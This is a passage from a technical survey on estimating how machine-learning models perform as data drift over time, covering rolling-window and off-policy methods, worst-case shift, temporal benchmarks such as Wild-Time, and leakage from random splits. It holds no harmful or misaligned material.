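The cube-root rule gives blocks of about two months here, close to the best rows, but every estimate is too small because the record contains only about as much information as ten independent days, however it is divided. The four-block estimate also varies widely. If the block means are roughly normal and independent, the estimated variance is less than half its expected value about a third of the time. With ten years of data and half-year blocks, the typical estimate would be only 8% too low.

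If the record includes one severe flu season, some resamples will contain that season twice and others will omit it, but none will contain a different severe season. The method also estimates only the uncertainty of the long-run average. A forecast of next month's mean has to include both that uncertainty and the monthly mean's variation around the average, which has a standard deviation of 0.024.

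### How far back to look

A team can estimate its model's current performance, rather than its long-run performance, by averaging over recent cases only. Including older cases gives a larger sample, but those cases may be out of date. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) developed an adaptive rolling window method that uses the data to set how far back the window goes.

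For a window containing B cases, they show that the error in the estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

max_j |μ_j − μ_t| + σ√(2 log(2/δ)/B) + 2M log(2/δ)/(3B).

Here μ_t is the model's expected loss in the current period, and μ_j is its expected loss in period j of the window. The first term is the bias from using old data. The other two terms measure noise, where σ² is the average variance of the loss within a period and M is the range of possible losses. A longer window reduces the noise but can only increase the bias.

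The analyst cannot compute the bias directly because the true μ's are unknown, so the method compares each window's average with the averages of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than their combined noise allowances, the excess counts as evidence of bias. For each window, the analyst adds the largest excess to the window's noise allowance, then picks the window with the smallest total.

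Suppose a triage model was right on 80% of last week's 100 cases, 82% of the last four weeks' 400, and 91% of the last half year's 2,600. A simplified noise allowance of two standard errors is 8, 3.8 and 1.1 points for the three windows. Each window's total is its allowance plus any difference from shorter windows beyond what noise would explain. The half-year average differs from the four-week average by 9 points, about 4 more than noise would explain, so its total is about 5. The four-week average differs from last week's by only 2 points, well within the noise, so its total stays at 3.8. One week alone has a total of 8. The four-week total is the lowest, so the team should use that window and estimate current accuracy at 82%.

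Han and colleagues prove that the chosen window's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error, and the method doesn't require the rate of change as an input. If there is one case per period and expected loss changes by at most Δ from one period to the next, the best window is about Δ^(−2/3) periods long and the error is about Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, the window is 100 periods long and the error is 0.1.

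The proof requires the datasets from different periods to be independent, but it allows correlated drift because it places no restriction on the sequence of distributions. It still holds if a flu wave makes this week resemble last week, provided that the cases in each week are independent draws from that week's distribution. Repeat visits by the same child would violate this independence, as would a long chatbot conversation that continues from one day to the next.

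The method ranks two models by applying the same procedure to the difference between their losses. With more than two models, it runs a knockout tournament. In these comparisons, the bias term depends only on changes in the gap between the models. If a flu wave reduces both models' accuracy equally, the method can use a long window to compare them even when it needs a short one to estimate either model's accuracy.

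The selection procedure was tested on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, during which prices changed abruptly. Each month it chose among ten price models. Its mean squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window (four months) and 0.095 for the longest (256 months, which in practice meant all the data). A second test estimated the share of machine-learning papers that were about deep learning. That share drifted slowly, so long windows had the lowest error. The procedure's error was 2.4, compared with 1.7 to 6.7 for the fixed windows. In both tests, the procedure did worse than the best fixed window but better than the worst. The experiments used looser settings than the theorem requires, so they are better evidence for the method than for the theorem's guarantee.

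The estimate is for the current period, and these tests scored it on other cases from that period. Using it as a forecast requires a limit on future drift. If expected accuracy can change by at most 0.2 points a day, the average over the next thirty days can differ from today's value by up to 3.1 points. The forecaster has to add this to the error in estimating today's value. Han and colleagues leave trends and seasons to future work. Last winter may be the best guide to the coming one, but a window of consecutive periods can't include it without also including the summer. Some forecasters instead extrapolate from earlier benchmark scores, which needs its own backtests.

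### Estimates from another system's logs

So far the team could run its model on old cases and check the answers. For a recommender system this isn't possible, because the logs only show how users reacted to what the old system recommended. Off-policy evaluation estimates from those logs how a new system would have done. The standard technique, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each recorded reward by

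(probability that the new system would make this choice) / (probability that the old one made it).

If the old system recommended a song to a certain kind of user 10% of the time and the new one would recommend it 50% of the time, each recorded click on it from those users counts five times. If tastes don't change, the average of these weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the new system's average reward.

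Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, examined what happens when tastes change. They assume that a system's expected reward moves by at most k per interaction. Averaging over the whole log of t interactions can then misestimate current performance by up to k(t − 1)/2. They describe the bias as growing with time, but their proof shows only that this upper limit grows. The actual bias may stay small if tastes go back and forth. Still, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, and a long log can give a precise estimate of an outdated value.

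Their remedy is to average only the last τ interactions, or to give older ones exponentially smaller weights. With a window, the bias is at most k(τ − 1)/2 and the variance is v/τ, where k is the maximum drift per interaction and v is the variance of one weighted reward. Minimising squared bias plus variance gives a window of roughly (2v/k²)^(1/3), which is the same −2/3 power of the drift speed that Han and colleagues found. With v = 1 and drift of at most one percentage point per thousand interactions, the best window is about 2,700 interactions.

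Jagerman and colleagues tested this on data from the music site LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. They simulated drift by dividing users into ten groups and creating an artificial user whose tastes changed from one group's to the next's, either gradually or suddenly. They then estimated the performance of ten recommenders and compared the estimates with the true values, which are known in a simulation. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths.

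| Data and type of change | Whole log | Sliding window | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, gradual | 6.03 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| LastFM, sudden | 7.79 | 3.04 | 2.98 |
| LastFM, none | 1.18 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Delicious, gradual | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Delicious, sudden | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Delicious, none | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Using recent data cut the error by about two thirds under gradual drift but increased it when nothing changed. A real team would probably gain less, because the experimenters chose the window and weights that gave the smallest error, which requires knowing the true values. The results concern current performance. The errors are averages over the ten recommenders, so they don't show how often the estimates ranked two of them correctly.

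### The worst plausible mix of cases

Another approach is to estimate how bad performance could become if the mix of cases changed by a given amount. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this with a single test set. The analyst chooses which variables may shift (W), which must keep their distribution (Z), and a fraction q. The method then searches for the part of the test data, of size q, on which the model does worst:

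worst-case loss = max_h (1/q) E[ h(W,Z) × L(W,Z) ], subject to E[ h | Z ] = q.

L is the model's expected loss for each kind of case, and h is the share of each kind to include, between 0 and 1. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. Choosing a fraction q is equivalent to letting any kind of case become up to 1/q times as common.

Suppose doctors order a blood test for 20% of patients at every age, and a diagnostic model is right for 75% of tested patients and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 91%. With ages held fixed and q = 0.5, the worst half of patients includes everyone who was tested, and they make up 40% of that half. Accuracy there is 87%, which is the lowest possible overall accuracy if the testing rate at most doubles and nothing else changes.

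Real data contain too many kinds of patient to tabulate, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use machine learning to estimate the expected loss. They add a correction that keeps errors in this step from distorting the result. They prove the estimate has valid confidence intervals under certain conditions, although the method needs large datasets when q is small.

The researchers tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used data from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A and held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. Hospital B, a real hospital in the same health network, supplied 96,574 visits by patients of similar age and sex, but its doctors ordered a particular lab test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. Using only Hospital A's data, the researchers found that the worst 39% of cases had a 23% testing rate. The model's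 accuracy at Hospital B was close to its estimated accuracy on that subset and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but it is one comparison with one model. The researchers needed Hospital B's testing rate to choose the fraction, which someone forecasting next year would have to guess. Actual performance should usually be better than a worst-case estimate, so a close match may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a rare disease. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients at Hospital A and 2.8% at Hospital B, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% and 97.2% accurate. The test compared different hospitals, so it provides no direct evidence about change over time.

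The method can also help rank models. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the sepsis model with one they had trained to withstand changes in testing habits. The second model did better as the fractions became smaller, and its lead was statistically significant at 10% and below. But each model was tested on its own worst cases, so the comparison shows which model performs better in its worst cases, and the other could still be more accurate next month.

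### Changes absent from the record

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that reweighting can change how often recorded events occur but can't add events that never occurred. In their example, data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Off-policy estimates have the same limitation. If the old recommender never showed a certain song, the probability in the denominator is zero and no weight can replace the missing reactions. Jagerman and colleagues avoided this by having their simulated recommender choose at random 20% of the time, which works only for songs already in the catalogue.

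A block bootstrap can't simulate an epidemic if the past data don't include one, and a rolling window adapts to a new kind of case only after some labelled examples have arrived. If a hospital starts a home-monitoring scheme in July, its records up to June contain no children sent home under the scheme. Estimating the model's error in July therefore requires either an assumption about how doctors will use the scheme or data from a hospital that already has one.

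## Benchmarks: how tests of shift over time are built

Benchmarks with dated cases compare a model's score on cases from its training years with its score on later ones. The choice of data, dates and scoring rule affects how large the drop in score looks and sometimes which model does best. Yao and colleagues released the main example, Wild-Time, in 2022, and four later benchmarks reuse its data or design.

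### Sources of dated data

Wild-Time has six tasks drawn from five datasets. In four, a model classifies yearbook portraits by the student's sex, satellite images by land use, news headlines by section, or research paper titles by field. In the other two, it uses hospital records of diagnoses and treatments to predict which patients will be readmitted within 15 days and which will die during their stay.

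Yao and colleagues sorted the research papers by update date, so the title of an old paper can count as new if the paper was later revised. They also kept only news sections that existed in every year, which excluded changes caused by sections being added or dropped. Both choices probably make the measured drift smaller than the real drift.

Security data change in a different way, because attackers adapt. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) uses ten years of network traffic to 348 decoy computers at Kyoto University. The researchers trained detectors on traffic from 2006–2010 without telling them which connections were attacks. They then tested the detectors on other traffic from the same years, on a near period (2011–2013) and on a far period (2014–2015). Performance fell as the test data got further in time from the training years, and in the far period the detectors did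 worse than random guessing. A measure of the distance between datasets suggests this happened because the attacks of 2014–2015 resembled the normal traffic of the training years.

Natural records seldom reveal the cause of a drop this clearly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate covariate shift from concept drift in their data. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, avoided the problem by creating the shifts themselves. They started with CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and chained together six kinds of change:

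- random noise in the pixels
- a rotation of 30 degrees
- a red tint
- a swap of the labels
- a rotation whose direction depends on the label
- the replacement of one subtype within a class by another

The red tint is pure covariate shift, and the label swap is pure concept drift. Two of the sequences end with the same images but apply noise, rotation and the label swap in different orders, so a difference in results can be traced to the order. A comparison model was also trained on 20,000 images from the final period, while the other methods had only 4,000. Extra images like these can't be collected for a benchmark that uses real photographs from a past decade.

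Ji and colleagues compared 16 ways of using old data to train a model for the final period. Pooling the old data and then adapting the model to the final period tended to work well, and methods that used the order of the periods did no better. They also ran the same methods on yearbook portraits, grouped by decade, to check whether the results held for real change. These tests cover training for a period that has already begun, so they don't show how a frozen model would perform afterwards.

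Artificial shifts are useful for finding causes, but the experimenter decides how large they are and how long they last. In one sequence, a red tint deepens at every step and never fades, whereas a flu wave eventually subsides. The drop in performance on such a sequence therefore doesn't indicate how large a drop a hospital should expect. Natural data contain realistic changes but cover only one history, which researchers can't repeat to see how much of a result is due to chance.

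### The length of a period

Most of Wild-Time uses one-year periods, but the hospital records come in three-year blocks because the database hides the exact year to protect patients' privacy. Averaging over a long period hides the movement within it. In the earlier autoregressive example, expected accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from day to day but less than 1 point from year to year, and the correlation between two days a year apart was almost zero. A benchmark with yearly periods would therefore miss most of that movement and all of its persistence.

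Flu seasons and school terms also mostly average out within a year, leaving slow changes such as new hairstyles, terminology and medical practice. Shorter periods would capture faster drift, but each would contain fewer cases. The yearbook task has about 500 test portraits a year, so at 80% accuracy each yearly score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

### The cut between training and test years

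For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried cuts that left between 40% and 80% of the timeline for training, and chose the one where ordinary training showed the largest gap between same-period and later performance. The table gives the results for ordinary training. Scores are the percentage of correct predictions, except for predicting deaths, where the score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

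| Task | Length of period | Later periods tested | Same-period score | Average later score | Worst later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1 year | 43 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| Satellite images | 1 year | 5 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 3 years | 2 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| Death in hospital | 3 years | 2 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
| News headlines | 1 year | 3 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
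| Paper titles | 1 year | 6 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

The paper gives conflicting dates for the satellite cut. Its image counts fit a cut after 2012, which leaves five test years.

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%. The scores in the table fall by an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the same-period score, so 20% looks high for ordinary training.

Neither figure is a base rate for deployed models, because Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially and gradually between training and test years. They excluded a rainfall dataset because the gap was too small, with a model trained on earlier months scoring 46.1% and one trained on all months scoring 47.6%. They also excluded a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance dropped too suddenly. The correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.72 with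 training data from all years and 0.36 with data from earlier years only.

Suppose a firm runs twenty models, of which fourteen lose nothing over time and six lose 11.5 points each. The average loss would be about 3.5 points, but a benchmark built from only those six would show 11.5. Choosing the cut with the largest gap would exaggerate the loss further. Even if the true gap were the same at every cut, the largest of five independent measurements, each with a standard error of 3 points, would on average be 3.5 points too high. Real cuts share much of their data, so the effect is probably smaller.

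Holzinger and Colletti show how much test results depend on the year chosen to separate training data from test data. They trained models on yearbook portraits up to each successive year and tested each model on all later years. The table shows results for their largest convolutional network, a type of model that builds its features from small patches of an image.

| Trained up to | Accuracy in that year | Average accuracy in later years |
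|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| 1944 | 97.1% | 80.2% |
| 1978 | 85.9% | 91.4% |
| 2012 | 93.2% | 98.2% |

A benchmark with a cut at 1944 would show a loss of 17 points, while one with a cut at 1978 would show a gain of 5. The rows for 1905 and 2012 are weaker evidence, because every model's score for 1905 is a multiple of ten, which suggests a tiny test set, and only one year comes after 2012.

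### The same-period reference

The size of a drop also depends on the reference score it is measured from. Yao and colleagues held out 10% of the cases from each training period (20% for the hospital tasks) and averaged the model's scores over those periods. Holzinger and Colletti held out 30% of every period but used only the latest training period as the reference. Both studies選 held-out cases at random within each period, which can inflate scores on time-ordered data.

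Averaging same-period scores over all training years favours models that do well on old data, which may not help them later. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests with a third of the training data and published the same-period and later scores for ten methods. The two scores gave nearly the same ranking of methods on the satellite images, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was only 0.18 on the paper titles. There, ordinary training came first in the same-period test but sixth on later papers, while a model updated year by year came sixth and then tied for first. Updating year by year gives the latest papers more influence but loses some accuracy on old ones. A same-period score from the latest year alone might have predicted the later ranking better.

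Neither reference shows whether later cases have simply become harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often mistake harder data for a failure to adapt. Let A(t,τ) be the accuracy in period τ of a model trained on period t. They compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on period τ itself:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ), capped at 1.

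Suppose a model scores 58% in its own year and 45% five years later, when a newly trained model scores 50%. Then g is 0.9. Of the 13-point drop, 8 points come from harder images, and retraining could recover only the other 5.

As evidence, Iovine and colleagues map the features of yearbook portraits by decade. Portraits of boys and girls form separate clusters in 1955–1964 and overlap more in later decades. Holzinger and Colletti's results partly agree. Their network was less accurate on portraits from 1978 than on those from 1944, even though it had 34 more years of training data, so the 1978 portraits were probably harder to classify. But the network trained on portraits up to 2012 was 98% accurate on those from 2013, so the difficulty doesn't seem to have kept rising.

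Yao and colleagues ran their own check for whether the later data was harder, by adding training data from the later periods. For news headlines, accuracy was 79.4% in the same period. In later years, it was 70.4% with earlier training data only and 78.1% with training data from all years. By this measure, harder headlines explain about 1 point of the 9-point drop. Difficulty also explains at most 3.4 points in four of the other tasks. The exception is hospital readmission, where the model trained on all years scored 57.2%, below the 61.3% of the model trained on earlier years. Most or all of that drop seems to come from harder cases.

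This check may underestimate difficulty. The test set contains every case from the later periods, so the added training data appear to include many of the test cases. If so, the model was trained on some of the answers it was tested on.

Iovine and colleagues' ratio can also make an old model look better than it is. In their version of ordinary training, the comparison model learns from a single year, so it may be poorly trained if that year has little data. The satellite data have 21,404 training images for 2012 but only 1,338 for 2007.

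They use g to derive a stability horizon, the longest gap at which an old model still reaches a chosen fraction of the new model's accuracy. With that fraction set at 0.6, which allows a 40% loss, a model updated year by year had an average horizon of 5.1 years on the satellite images. Their drift horizon, the time until changes in accuracy add up to a set limit, averaged 6.4 years. For eight of the ten starting years, the limit was not reached within the six years observed. Iovine and colleagues recorded each of these as 7 years, so the average mostly reflects the length of the observation window.

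All these measures need labelled cases from the later period, so they can explain a drop in performance but not predict it. Errors caused by harder cases are just as bad for people who rely on the model, but a team deciding whether to retrain it needs to know the cause.

### One cut, a stream or a full grid

A single cut produces one performance path from one starting date. Wild-Time's stream protocol instead updates the model in each period and tests it on the next K periods. If R_{i,j} is the score in period j of the model trained through period i, and there are N starting periods, the average is

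(1/(NK)) × Σ_i Σ_{k=1}^{K} R_{i,i+k}.

K is ten years for the portraits, six for the satellite images and paper titles, three for the headlines, and one three-year block for the hospital tasks. The inner average is a window mean, and the stream produces one for each starting date. These means are close to what someone forecasting a deployment needs. Yao and colleagues plot them by date, and the formula combines them into one number.

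Neighbouring windows share most of their test years, so counting windows overstates the amount of evidence. The yearbook data contain 74 complete ten-year windows but at most eight that don't overlap.

Holzinger and Colletti extend the stream to a full grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. They fill it for three kinds of data:

- yearbook portraits, in 104 yearly periods from 1905 to 2013
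- Amazon reviews, in 20 half-years from 2014 to 2023, where the model predicts the star rating from the text
- research papers, in 26 yearly periods from 2000 to 2025, where it assigns seven subject categories

A model's decay is the difference between its average on the diagonal, where the test period is also the last training period, and its average over all cells with later test periods.

The calculation gives early cutoffs too much influence. A model trained up to the first year is tested on 103 later years, while one trained up to the second-last year is tested on only one. About the earliest 30% of the yearbook cutoffs supply half of the future cells, although every cutoff counts equally on the diagonal. Early models also had little training data, so some of the measured decay comes from a shortage of data rather than drift.

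The three convolutional networks have an average decay of 13.3 points over the whole grid. Holzinger and Colletti also report results for four evenly spaced cutoffs, and the average across these, weighted equally, is 3.3 points. Four cutoffs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large enough that the grid's average poorly predicts the drop from any particular date.

The definition of the task also affects how much performance drops. On research papers, most types of model in Holzinger and Colletti's tests lost only about 3 points, from same-period scores of 97 to 98. Wild-Time's models lost 8 points from 54 on titles from the same archive. Wild-Time used 172 categories instead of seven and measured accuracy, whereas Holzinger and Colletti measured how well a model ranks papers within each category.

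The grid supports a more favourable view of offline scores for ranking models than Holzinger and Colletti take. They conclude that same-period accuracy doesn't predict robustness, because the most accurate models lost the most accuracy. The largest convolutional network fell from 92.7% to 79.0%, while the smallest multilayer perceptron, a simpler network, fell only from 69.4% to 62.3%. But the convolutional network was still far more accurate after the drop.

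Adding each model's decay to its future score gives its same-period score, so the two rankings can be compared. On the portraits, the 14 models with the best same-period scores were also the best 14 on future years, in the same order, and the rank correlation over all 21 models is 0.99. On the Amazon reviews, the rank correlation over 19 models is 0.96, and the model with the best same-period score ranked second on future data.

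These figures are averages over many cutoffs, and the models are easy to rank because they differ widely in quality. Same-period scores would be less useful for choosing between two models a point apart. In the yearbook data, the models' accuracies converge and sometimes cross at the longest gaps, where all of them approach random guessing. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, two of the three recurrent networks, which read text word by word, dropped three and five places in the ranking when tested on later reviews.

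### Attempts to close the gap

Yao and colleagues tested 13 training methods, including ordinary training. Some of the alternatives updated the model year by year, some looked for features that stay useful across years, and others learned from altered copies of the images or averaged several stages of training. None beat ordinary training on all six tasks, and five methods scored best on at least one. Even with the best method for each task, chosen with hindsight, later scores averaged 8.1 points below ordinary training's same-period scores. The choice of cut-off dates, if anything, favoured the alternatives, because Yao and colleagues chose the dates at which ordinary training lost most.

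Another idea is to predict the future model from past ones. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on monthly news and on four of Wild-Time's datasets. They trained a series of models in which each started from the parameters of the one before. They then tried averaging the past parameters, shrinking the latest ones towards zero, and extrapolating their most recent change. For the latest parameters θ_t and those from Δ periods earlier, the extrapolation is

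θ_future = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−Δ}) / Δ,

where α sets the size of the step. To choose α without using future data, they went back one period, built forecasts from the models available then, and kept the value that worked best on current data. Some earlier researchers had tuned such methods on data from the future, which makes them look better than they would be in use.

None of the methods consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking the parameters helped on the news tasks but gave weaker results on the Wild-Time data. Extrapolation did worse than using the latest model unchanged. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues tuned α on future news articles. The best value changed from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that a step against the recent trend would have worked better in those months.

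Drift can be correlated over time without its trends continuing. In the autoregressive path from the theory section, successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − f)/2. At f = 0.95 this is −0.025, so yesterday's change is almost no help in predicting today's. Model parameters may not follow such a process, but if they did, the latest model would be hard to beat and extrapolation would add mostly noise.

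The latest model still goes out of date. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, a model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later news than a model updated every month. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text. They conclude that generalising to the future requires explicit assumptions about how the data will change. Later backtests evaluated larger language models in a similar way, and some of these backtests used Wild-Time's paper titles.

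### What the summary scores leave out

The average over later periods estimates the window mean. Yao and colleagues also report the score in the worst later period, which can change the ranking. In predicting deaths, a method called CORAL-T had the best average score, 78.0, but scored 64.8 in its worst period, slightly below ordinary training's 65.8. GroupDRO-T, which trains for the worst stretch of past data, averaged 76.9 and never fell below 71.4, so a hospital that cared most about its worst periods would choose it.

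Worst scores are hard to compare across tasks, because the minimum of many periods tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. The portraits task has 43 test years and a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance alone would put its worst year about 4 points below the average. The actual difference is 16 points, so most of it is real variation. The hospital tasks have only two test periods each, so their worst scores are weak evidence of how bad a future period could be.

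The next table covers the main scores that each benchmark defines.

| Source | Main summary | Worst period | Variance across periods | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Average over later periods | Yes | No | No |
| Dragoi and colleagues | Separate averages for near and far years | No | No | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Score in the final period | No | No | No |
| Madaan and colleagues | Average over coming periods | No | No | No |
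| Iovine and colleagues | Accuracy relative to a newly trained model, and time until it drops | No | No | No |
| Holzinger and Colletti | Average over all future cells, and decay | No | No | No |

Wild-Time publishes standard deviations, but they measure variation between training runs with different random seeds. A model's scores could be the same in every run and still vary widely from year to year. Holzinger and Colletti plot accuracy against time since training, but they average it over starting dates, so good and bad years partly cancel out.

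Holzinger and Colletti's public grids contain the missing information. In each row, the entries to the right of the diagonal show how one frozen model performs over time. Anyone could calculate the variance and autocorrelation of those entries, after allowing for sampling noise.

Most other benchmarks have too few periods to estimate autocorrelation well. Outside the yearbook task, Wild-Time has at most six test periods per task. For five yearly scores and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the rough formula given earlier for the bias in the estimate, −(1 + 3f)/n, equals −0.5, so the estimate would average about zero. The yearbook portraits cover enough years for a usable estimate, but only of persistence from one year to the next. A team that monitors a model daily or monthly would still need its own records.

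## Split comparisons: how random splits inflate scores on time-ordered data

If cases close together in time are similar and a team holds out a random tenth of a year's cases for testing, most of the test cases will closely resemble a case in the training data. The model can score well by recalling that case, but next year's cases will have no such match. Studies that score the same models on random and chronological splits provide evidence mainly about the level of scores and the ranking of models, and only a little about the spread of scores.

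### Near-copies in the training data

Suppose a team trains a model on a random 80% of a video's frames and tests it on the rest. At 25 frames a second, neighbouring frames are 0.04 seconds apart, and about 96% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A model that gave each test frame the label of its closest training frame would score almost perfectly but might be useless on the next video.

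Daily readings work the same way. In an invented example, a lake's temperature varies around its seasonal norm with a standard deviation of 2°C, and its departures follow the autoregressive process from the theory section with f = 0.95. If the readings from the day before and the day after are known, the error of the best estimate has a standard deviation of

s √((1 − f²)/(1 + f²)),

or 0.45°C. A forecast from past readings alone has a typical error of 0.62°C one day ahead and 1.95°C thirty days ahead. A random split mostly tests the filling of one-day holes, while a model that runs for a month without new data has to make the harder forecasts.

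*RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, shows that random splits can also leak a day's weather from one station to another. About 80% of the other stations' records for the forecast day end up in the training data. *RainCheck* tested whether a model given only the station and the date would learn that day's weather from them. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.889. Under the chronological split, no model did better than 0.879, even with the previous week's rainfall as an input. To check the cause, the researchers gave another date-only model the other stations' average rainfall on the forecast day, and its AUC in the chronological test rose from 0.849 to 0.921.

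### Reposts and citations

A cascade is the spread of one item, such as the reposts of a message or the citations of a paper. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, tested seven models that predict how much a cascade will grow. They used three protocols:

- Random Cascade assigns whole cascades to training or test at random, whatever their dates. The model sees the early growth of each one and predicts the growth that follows.
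- Full Temporal cuts the calendar into four equal windows. The model learns to predict activity in window 2 from window 1, and the test asks it to predict window 4 from window 3.
- Inductive User keeps these windows but allows no user to appear in both the training and the test data.

The table gives errors in predicting citation growth for papers in American Physical Society (APS) journals over five-year windows. The error is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual growth.

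| Model | Random Cascade | Full Temporal | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.06 | 2.66 | 151% |
| CasTemp | 1.07 | 1.92 | 80% |
| CasCN | 1.19 | 2.50 | 109% |
| CTCP | 1.36 | 2.80 | 107% |
| DeepHawkes | 1.43 | 2.52 | 76% |
| VNOIP | 1.74 | 2.40 | 38% |
| CasDo | 2.08 | 4.84 | 133% |

CasFlow ranked first under the random split, but Peng and colleagues' own model, CasTemp, ranked first under the time-ordered split. The two were within 1% of each other under the random split, so that change alone means little. The order of the other six models, including CasFlow, changed more. Among those six, VNOIP rose from fifth to first and CasFlow fell from first to fourth, and the rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.14.

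The APS result didn't repeat on the other three datasets, which cover Twitter hashtags, posts on the Chinese network Weibo and product promotions on the shopping site Taobao. The seven models had lower error under the chronological split in 14 of the 21 comparisons. CasTemp ranked first under both splits on all three datasets, and the rank correlations between the splits were 0.86, 0.57 and 0.93.

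Part of the APS gap may come from differences between the protocols' tasks rather than from leakage. Random Cascade follows each paper from its publication, while Full Temporal counts citations in a calendar window to papers of any age that were also cited in the previous window. User overlap between training and test data can't explain the gap, because Peng and colleagues report that it was lower under the random split (7%) than under the chronological one (17.5%).

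### Android malware

In malware detection, the near-copies are members of the same family. Attackers release many variants of one program, and a detector that has learned one variant can often recognise the others. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of which were malicious. They began with ten-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

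| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The order of the two detectors stayed the same, but DREBIN's lead grew from 8 points to 26. Both detectors did much better when tested on the past than on the future, although both tests kept the training and test periods separate. New malware families are a likely reason. Training data from later years may include old families that are still circulating, but data from 2014 can't include families that didn't exist yet. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

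Two newer benchmarks compare held-out apps from the training period with apps from later years. In *McNdroid* (2026), models trained on apps from 2013 did best on other apps from the same period and much worse on later ones, but their performance did not always decline as the gap grew. In *LAMDA* (2025), F1 recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 after a low in 2018. The measured loss therefore depends on which later years the researchers test.

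A chronological split also depends on correct dates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two malware datasets that both follow the 2018 rules. All five detectors tested scored higher on one than on the other, even over the same years, 2014 to 2018. One dataset dates an app by its first submission to VirusTotal, a scanning service, and the other by a timestamp inside the app that attackers can easily change. For malware published on Google Play in 2022 and 2023, Chow and colleagues found that the VirusTotal dates matched the real publication dates hardly better than random dates did, so a split by such dates still mixes apps from different periods.

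### Tables of business data

Random splits usually inflate scores less when models predict from tables, where each row is a case such as an insurance quote or a food delivery. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of eight such datasets, compares three chronological splits with three shuffled ones of the same sizes. On six of the datasets, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a larger lead over neural networks under the shuffled splits than under the chronological ones. TabR, which looks up similar training rows before it predicts and so is well placed to exploit near-copies of test rows, also benefited from shuffling. It beat a plain neural network on the insurance and cooking-time data under the shuffled splits, but trailed it on both in the benchmark's standard chronological test.

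Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random cross-validation with walk-forward testing, which trains each model on all data up to a date and tests it on the next period. Because early walk-forward models have less training data, Roth also ran a control with the same training sizes but shuffled rows. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, though only 57% of the datasets showed any increase. On 92 currency datasets, where past prices should help little, the difference was −0.006.

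The individual results behind the average are quite unstable. For credit-card fraud, the effect was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions and 0.013 on the full 284,000. An error of about 0.01 in a model's score is small for most purposes, but it would be enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Random splits can still be useful for building a model. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept TabReD's future test sets and changed only how the earlier data were divided between training and validation, the part used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. With a random division, performance on the future test sets improved by 2.17% on average, but its standard deviation across training runs rose by 154%. With their own chronological division, performance improved by 2.18% and the standard deviation rose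 by only 17%. The improvement from random division doesn't imply that the score on a random validation set is a good forecast of later performance.

### Telling leakage from real change

A chronological split removes near-copies and at the same time tests the model in a period when conditions may really have changed. If accuracy drops from 92% to 81%, either could be responsible. A team can separate them by training on equal amounts of data and testing in three ways:

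1. Test on random days of the training year, with their neighbours left in the training data.
2. Test on whole blocks of days from that year, after deleting the days around each block from the training data.
3. Test on days after the training year, with a gap of the same length before them.

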